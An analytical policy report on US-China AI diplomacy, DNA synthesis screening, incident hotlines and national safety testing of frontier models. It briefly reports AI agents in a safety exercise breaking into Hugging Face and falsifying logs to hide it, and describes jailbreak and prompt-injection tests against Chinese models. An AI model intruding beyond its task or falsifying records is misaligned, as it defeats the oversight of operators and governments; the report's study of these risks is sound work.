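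Screening is also cheap. British researchers estimate that compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would save £3.50 in pandemic losses for every £1 spent. Any such estimate rests on a guess about how likely an attack is, since no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The costs are easier to measure. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 when a person did it and $1.18 with help from AI.

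ChinaTalk argues that screening cannot be a serious competitive burden if the largest companies do it voluntarily. But Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and that a rival who skips it may win the customer. Both can be right, because a burden that is trivial for a country can still decide which company gets an order. This is a good reason to make screening compulsory, and it explains why some suppliers are asking for regulation.

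A government that promised screening but quietly let its companies skip it would save them a few dollars per customer and endanger its own population. But each country's screening becomes more useful when the other also screens, because an attacker has fewer places to buy DNA. A government that doubts the other will act might therefore delay its own rules, even though neither wants to cheat. Published screening totals could remove much of that doubt.

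The United States may be able to spread screening to other countries without an agreement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers will adopt American standards to keep American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that began using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Chinese companies might do the same if they can still sell to customers who want those grants.

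Other American policies could remove that incentive, since a supplier that loses its American customers has one less reason to meet American standards. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the American government is due to publish a list of Chinese and other "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December and has proposed a ban on certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology.

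### What screening cannot do

According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, objected that the new American policy leaves a problem with orders split among several companies. Companies could catch more of these orders if they compared records, but they regard their customers' orders as confidential and may be in different countries.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the user's own laboratory, could bypass suppliers altogether. NTI (2023) warned that they might disrupt a market in which nearly all synthetic DNA came from companies that screened orders. The November policy requires new machines to run only jobs that approved software has cleared, but it does not require owners to replace older machines. The danger is limited for now. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* predicts that the machines will improve rapidly over the next decade, though competition from the large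 suppliers may hold back sales.

Governments will also be unwilling to share the cases that companies flag. Sharing matters because a buyer who is refused can try another supplier. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and each catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order to a randomly chosen supplier has a 28 percent chance of getting through. If refusals have no consequences, someone who tries three suppliers has about a 63 percent chance that at least one will fill the order. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance stays at 28 percent. Screening therefore needs police to follow up on refusals as well as software to flag orders. If a company in Boston refused an order, a company in Shenzhen that received the same order would think it was a first attempt unless somebody had passed on a warning.

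Beijing tends to hide embarrassing biological incidents, as it did with SARS. American officials might worry about giving the Chinese police the names of people a company merely found suspicious. ChinaTalk suggests that neutral organisations such as IBBIS could help build confidence first. A narrower arrangement might cover only confirmed attempts to obtain a pandemic pathogen. This would protect most customers' privacy but miss doubtful cases that become alarming only when someone sees them together.

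Showing a rival that screening works can also reveal to attackers which companies screen. IFP thinks much of the benefit of screening comes from attackers not knowing this, and it advises against publishing lists of companies that screen. National totals would not identify individual companies. The American policy is riskier in this respect because scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, and attackers could probably find out too.

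The most important limit of screening is that it does not restrain a state's own weapons programme. A supplier has to decide whether its customer is legitimate, and a government can declare that its military laboratories are. It can also exempt them from the rules, make its own DNA, or use natural pathogens, as the Soviet programme did for decades. Even if every Chinese company screened perfectly, the State Department would still have questions about Chinese military research on toxins, and Beijing would learn nothing from American screening about the work of American biodefence laboratories.

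Screening does not involve military laboratories, so neither government has to open them to foreign inspectors. But successful screening would be poor evidence that a biological weapons ban was working. A government could sincerely work to keep pathogens from terrorists while developing biological weapons itself, much as the Soviet Union fought smallpox while turning it into a weapon.

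## Government talks on AI between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Each government can require DNA screening at home without asking the other. To warn each other of an AI accident or to compare ways of testing models, they have to talk. They held one official meeting on AI in 2024, none for more than two years, and several in 2026. Much of what the press reported from these meetings rests on one government's account or on an official's spoken remarks:

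| Meeting | What both governments put in writing | What rests on one side's account or on spoken remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint document | Each side's description of the talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China announced a government dialogue on AI, which an American official had mentioned in public |
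| New York, 20 September 2026 | Nothing at the time | China called this the first AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September 2026 | A dialogue, a date for its next round, and an incident channel | The White House said that both leaders would call AI "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No known text on AI | China reported a pledge of more cooperation, and American officials spoke of "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

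### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva meeting followed a November 2023 decision to hold formal talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. One reason may be that the two governments sent different kinds of people. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society, by contrast, describes the whole channel as run by generalists with neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models.

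Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier talks on climate change. Washington, by contrast, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, because no inspector can tell from outside whether a person or a program makes the final decision. But leaders have strong reasons of their own not to hand that decision to a machine, so the statement was easy to believe and probably changed little.

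The talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming team to continue them, and who recalls that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire". Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on how the Geneva channel was staffed. The way the talks revived suggests that politics mattered more, though better staffing might have given them some defenders in Washington. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and within weeks officials were discussing an emergency channel.

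In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, had already said much the same. But Washington had not issued a matching statement by the time Asia Society published its analysis.

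Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, in New York on 20 September, as part of wider trade negotiations. The Chinese commerce ministry gave no details of the AI discussion (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A source told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that Washington also wanted to raise the alleged Chinese distillation of American models, which means training a model on another model's answers.

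The two governments made AI part of the trade talks, so its negotiators now have their presidents' confidence, which those in Geneva lacked. But Bessent has a small staff, and his department has little experience with AI. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan, and either government could suspend the AI talks over another dispute.

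Xi's state visit to Washington began three days after the New York talks. At its end, each government published a short passage on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
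| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Neither passage defines "incident" or mentions biological weapons or model testing. The November exchange was the only promise with a date.

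The most visible difference is in what each side calls the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". AI researchers normally use that term only for a system far more capable than any human, so an American reader could wrongly conclude that the channel is only for accidents with such systems. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "AI".

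### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent did not say what he meant by "best practices", which could range from a list of dangers worth testing for to the tests themselves, which are much riskier to share. The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.

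Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides also promised to cooperate more on AI.

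Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

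Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two different descriptions of it from the interview. Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would bar a drone from choosing a target without a person, but the second would allow it if a person had launched the operation.

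The understanding is known from Bessent's account, and VOA points out that it appears in no written statement from the meeting. Xi's public remarks about human control are consistent with it, but the published Chinese account of them does not mention the armed forces. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

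It would also be harder to keep than the Lima statement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. A commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who does not, and outsiders can seldom tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just accepted the machine's recommendation. A state could therefore gain a lot by cheating and would be almost impossible to catch, so it would have little reason for restraint.

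The AI dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to *China-US AI Dialogue Takes the Stage* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the meeting was still due that month. As of 5 December it is unclear whether it took place, or whether the two sides have exchanged any methods of testing models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

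### How an incident channel would work

The usual precedent is the Moscow-Washington hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct line. The line, popularly called the red telephone, connected teleprinters, because written messages are harder to misunderstand than a hurried conversation through interpreters. The two sides enciphered the messages on commercially made machines, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

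The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast, and American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean launched planes to help it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers and might have mistaken the launch for an American attack on Egypt. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were for.

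Johnson could explain the planes because his own navy had sent them. But an AI incident may involve a private company's software, and the president may know nothing about it. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA.

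If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from an American company hiding evidence of their activity. Tsinghua CISS warns that the two governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. To prevent that mistake, the incident channel would need several things that a teleprinter link did not.

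Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Companies can only report incidents they notice, and the falsified logs could have misled OpenAI's own staff, so the rules would also need to require monitoring.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The imagined break-in at the Chinese cloud company would meet Triolo's test immediately, but it would meet Chan's only if it caused serious harm, and by then a warning would be less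 useful. However, if every case of unauthorised access led to an alert, the people receiving the alerts might stop paying attention.

The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging minor alerts and leaders hearing only about grave ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says news of an incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

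Public statements do not specify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests having technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators run it. In Washington, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main group of model testers. But AI companies work with it voluntarily, and it cannot order them to shut anything down. The White House's cyber office tried to take charge of advanced AI earlier in 2026, and by November Trump had replaced its director. Asia Society finds a similar split in China, where no agency clearly has both the expertise to judge a frontier model and the power to act.

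A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how either government could convince the other that an incident was an accident and that no deliberate attack was under way. A government's assurance proves little, because an attacker would give the same one.

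A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is better evidence, because it would spoil a real attack. Suppose that Beijing would otherwise consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and that Washington would send an early warning after 60 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks. If the warning comes, the probability of an attack falls from 50 percent to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 percent.

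If no warning comes and Beijing finds the intruders itself, the probability rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69 percent.

These figures are only illustrative, but they show a danger in setting up the channel before companies have to report. Once Beijing expects warnings, it will treat silence as a bad sign, even if the White House is silent only because the company has told it nothing. The two governments could then be worse off than with no channel.

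Washington could add to its warning by handing over the agents' instructions and the company's original records. But these might show Chinese experts how an American laboratory tests models for cyberattacks and which weaknesses the agents exploited. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the governments protect such information.

As with an outbreak, the two governments could begin with a warning that doesn't explain the cause. If Washington told Beijing how to shut the AI agents out, Chinese engineers could try the instructions and see whether the intrusion stopped. They would not have to trust the Americans about the cause, and a government behind the attack would be reluctant to tell its victim how to stop it.

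### What each side wants

In the July 2026 conversation published by Brookings (2026), a speaker named Edelman said that unofficial US-China talks on AI rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Bessent takes a similar view of the official talks. He wants to reduce shared risks while the two countries keep competing, and he told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". He said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails.

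Xi has spoken more consistently about keeping AI under human control. His government also wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as Guo said on 28 September, according to Xinhua. American officials have shown no interest in giving the UN that role.

Some Chinese commentators suspect that Washington hopes to contain China while it talks about safety. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks that the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent would probably agree. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington and nine partner countries signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains, and the Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Chinese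 officials objected to both. Anyone in Beijing who sees these measures as containment will also be wary of a testing standard that American companies already meet and Chinese ones do not. Xi still greeted Trump warmly two days after the new restrictions.

Former American officials who favour the talks have given Beijing another reason for caution. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends the talks as a way to see where China is going with AI and where it is succeeding or failing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That is a good reason for Washington to send a delegation, but also for the Chinese delegation to say very little, just as states refuse inspectors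 who might learn where to strike.

Modest expectations for the talks may be the most realistic. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each side explained how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, although he values the talks as a confidence-building measure. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Calls to slow AI development go beyond anything either government has put on the agenda.

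McGuire and Chan draw different lessons from the American lead in AI. McGuire sees it as an obstacle as long as China hopes to catch up, while Chan believes it helps because it makes Trump feel secure enough to approve the talks. Both can be right, since a government that is ahead can talk with less risk but would give up more by accepting limits. If China does catch up, Washington may become more nervous about comparing test methods, but it would also have a reason to negotiate limits.

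## Safety tests of American and Chinese AI models

American and Chinese officials would bring very different experience to any exchange of methods for testing models before release. In the United States, companies can choose whether to let the government test their models for dangerous abilities. In China, companies must pass an official review before releasing a model, and much of that review concerns political content.

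### Voluntary tests in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's main tester of AI models, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the main subjects are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

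CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers sometimes provide a version with weakened safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just how often it refuses.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release (Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The National Security Agency and two other agencies are to build a classified benchmark to determine which models the order covers. Tom's Hardware notes that no company needs a licence, so a developer can decline to take part. Secrecy makes it harder for developers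 to train a model to a particular score on the benchmark, but it also prevents Beijing from knowing how strict the American tests are.

The public learns most about safety tests from the developers themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its highest grade to Anthropic and failing grades only to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, therefore oversimplifies when it claims that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation while Chinese developers do neither.

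### Compulsory review in China

Sheehan says China has the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that to pass the review before release, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable. A model could meet all these requirements and still help a user plan a cyberattack.

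Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference, finds that Chinese authorities still focus more on political content than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. Several people argued that American chip controls make safety worse by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. This may be true, but people who want the controls lifted also have an interest in saying it.

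Official Chinese guidance is giving more attention to the graver dangers. In September 2026 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its preface warns that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. Separate appendices explain how to grade risks and how to manage those of AI agents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about loss of control in the previous version.

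The framework is guidance and has no legal force of its own. In Chinese Press' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A compulsory safety standard for AI agents is still being drafted, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, runs the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's testing. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)). It has published unfavorable results from an earlier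 round, in which it found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the French AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025)). In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the association mainly represented China in international conversations and did not seem set up to test frontier models. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would therefore have needed to find other Chinese testers.

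### Testing a rival's models without permission

American testers don't need China's consent to examine most of its best models, because the developers publish the weights. By Just Security's count, CAISI issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026.

The most thorough of these to describe its methods covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) tested in April. The testers ran the model on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To make sure that they had installed it properly, they first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores. They had committed themselves to a set of tests beforehand, so they could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. Two of the nine tests used questions that are not public, which makes it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model on them. These are six of the results, next to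 those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
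| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a pupil with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100 percent as ability pulls ahead. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five fields. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800. That gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task roughly 13 times as good, so it should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

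CAISI then found that the American model DeepSeek V4 most resembled was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models only two months old. Both results can be accurate for the tests used, but DeepSeek chose tests on which its model does well. The first three rows of the table, taken alone, would suggest that China had nearly caught up.

Estimates of the gap vary. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the Chinese lag at about four months in some cases, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to Dagens PS' *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish article that cites the Financial Times. CAISI's trend lines show the gap widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index in which it has stayed about the same, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI fixed its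 tests in advance, so its scores deserve more trust than that suspicion implies. Its eight-month figure still depends on a judgement about which five fields to test and whether to weight them equally.

The Chinese side has mostly cited its own figures. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The article was not a reply to CAISI, and a percentage cannot refute a lag measured in months. In the table above, the gap is 3 percentage points in mathematics but 39 in hacking.

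CAISI's findings about safeguards are more alarming than its findings about ability. In 2025 it compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones. When testers used known tricks to bypass the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models (CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). The testers also planted hostile instructions in material the models read while working for a user. DeepSeek's model was on average 12 times as likely to follow them as the American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

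Chinese officials had an easy reason to dismiss CAISI's report as hostile. When the report came out, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it in a statement on NIST's website as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI dominates. An article in Just Security proposes that the government use such tests as grounds for restricting Chinese models, in a programme that also aims to degrade China's AI developers. But CAICT's finding about coding models supports CAISI's, and CAICT has no motive to make Chinese companies look careless.

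Testers can miss problems even when they have a model's weights. CAISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a test in English alone would have been misleading. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A tester using only ordinary programming tasks would not have seen this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

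Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, and American testers, not Chinese ones, receive versions with weakened safeguards. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His government cannot independently measure that danger as closely as CAISI measures the risks of DeepSeek's models. Neither government can use published weights to examine a model that the other country's companies are still training, and once the weights are public, nobody can recall them.

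### Joint tests among allies

Britain and the United States jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, reported their results on the 23rd in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

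One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it six and seven times. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most dangerous kind of control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

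The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but these did not stop it from attempting any of this. An ordinary user might therefore get more help with a cyberattack from Kimi K3, the weaker model. In late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried the headline "Kimi curbs cyber offense", but it is unclear whether the foreign test influenced the change.

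The United States and nine other governments share test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member. Members have run a pilot joint test using two members' software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

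Testers who use the same software can still get different results. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, tend to be lower than other testers' scores. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the instructions a model receives, the tools it works with and the amount of text it is allowed to produce.

Some Chinese experts would like a larger part in this work. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, chaired the first meeting of a new TC260 group on AI safety standards. He suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI. Before an American regulator could rely on a certificate from Shanghai, the two countries would have to show each other much of how they test so that they could agree on the instructions, tools and limits.

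### Which research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues set out to find which kinds of technical safety research are least risky to do with a rival. The group includes researchers from Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They consider four kinds of work:

- ways to verify claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model
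- protocols, meaning written procedures for matters such as reporting incidents or responding when a model crosses a danger threshold
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software
- evaluations, the tests of what a model can do.

Joint research could make AI more powerful everywhere, including in ways that neither government wants. Verification seldom does this, because it checks a claim someone has already made. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Shared software is riskier, since a tool that speeds up safety research may also speed up other research. However, so many tools already exist that one more may not matter. Evaluations do not improve a model by themselves, but a hard test gives developers a target.

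A government that is ahead worries more about gains that go mainly to its rival. Testers often look for the prompts that bring out a model's best performance, and those prompts are useful to anybody. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Verification can avoid helping a rival in this way if the two sides agree in advance on what it will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution.

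Work on AI can also expose other secrets, such as the weaknesses in a country's computer networks, which researchers need to know to estimate how much damage a model could do to them. Verification carries considerable risk too. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owners guard it, and a verification method built into the chips may require detailed knowledge of their design. Protocols expose little if they stay general.

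The last danger is sabotage. A partner could hide a back door in shared software or use shared computers for weapons work. A back door in a verification system would be especially damaging because it would let a cheat appear honest. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. Protocols don't give either side access to the other's systems, and their main risk is that a state or company will write the standard to suit itself.

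Bucknall and colleagues rank verification and protocols as the least risky areas because both can work with information that the parties already share or have chosen to disclose. They do not measure the benefits, and protocols are safe to share partly because they contain so little. A procedure for responding to a dangerous test result is as easy to copy as the simple lock in Ding's study, but the document does not show whether anybody follows it. Their assessment of verification concerns research into methods. Two governments may be willing to design a chip-counting system together but still refuse to let each other's inspectors use it.

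A test for pathogen design could itself help people build more dangerous models or weapons. Testers need correct answers to mark a model's responses, so the marking scheme may contain the knowledge they hope the model lacks. The choice of questions shows which steps specialists consider difficult. As with a test for cyberattacks, a developer could also use the scores to train a more dangerous model. A test for false or biased answers carries much less of this risk, and Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting with such subjects.

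Testers can sometimes evaluate a model without showing its developer the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure systems that allow this. Open-weight models don't require such systems, because testers can run the models themselves. American testers could run a secret biology test on a Chinese open-weight model and tell Beijing only that the model had failed. But Beijing could not check this warning, which would come from a government that has used test results to advertise American products. For Beijing to trust the warning, the Americans would need a way to prove that the test was honest without revealing its contents.

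### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", in which each country sets its own precautions, avoids much of this problem because neither has to act on the other's test results. The two countries could still learn from each other. The Americans know more about testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading an operator's control. The Chinese have four years' practice in registering models, writing technical standards with industry and revising rules as the technology changes. Where exchanging methods seemed too risky, they could discuss their general approach to testing.

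Sheehan also hopes to calm the AI race a little. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's precautions tend to assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. He would leave the less sensitive subjects to unofficial experts and treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

A precaution that takes time becomes a problem when the rival does not slow down too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and adds that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

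A 30-day test before each release would delay American developers' releases by a month only once, because they can train the next model while the government tests the current one. That delay would use up at most about an eighth of the measured American lead if the lead is eight months, or a quarter if it is four. The 90 days in the draft order would have used up at most three quarters of a four-month lead. Competition with China is therefore a poor reason to skip a short test, though a long pause in training would slow development itself.

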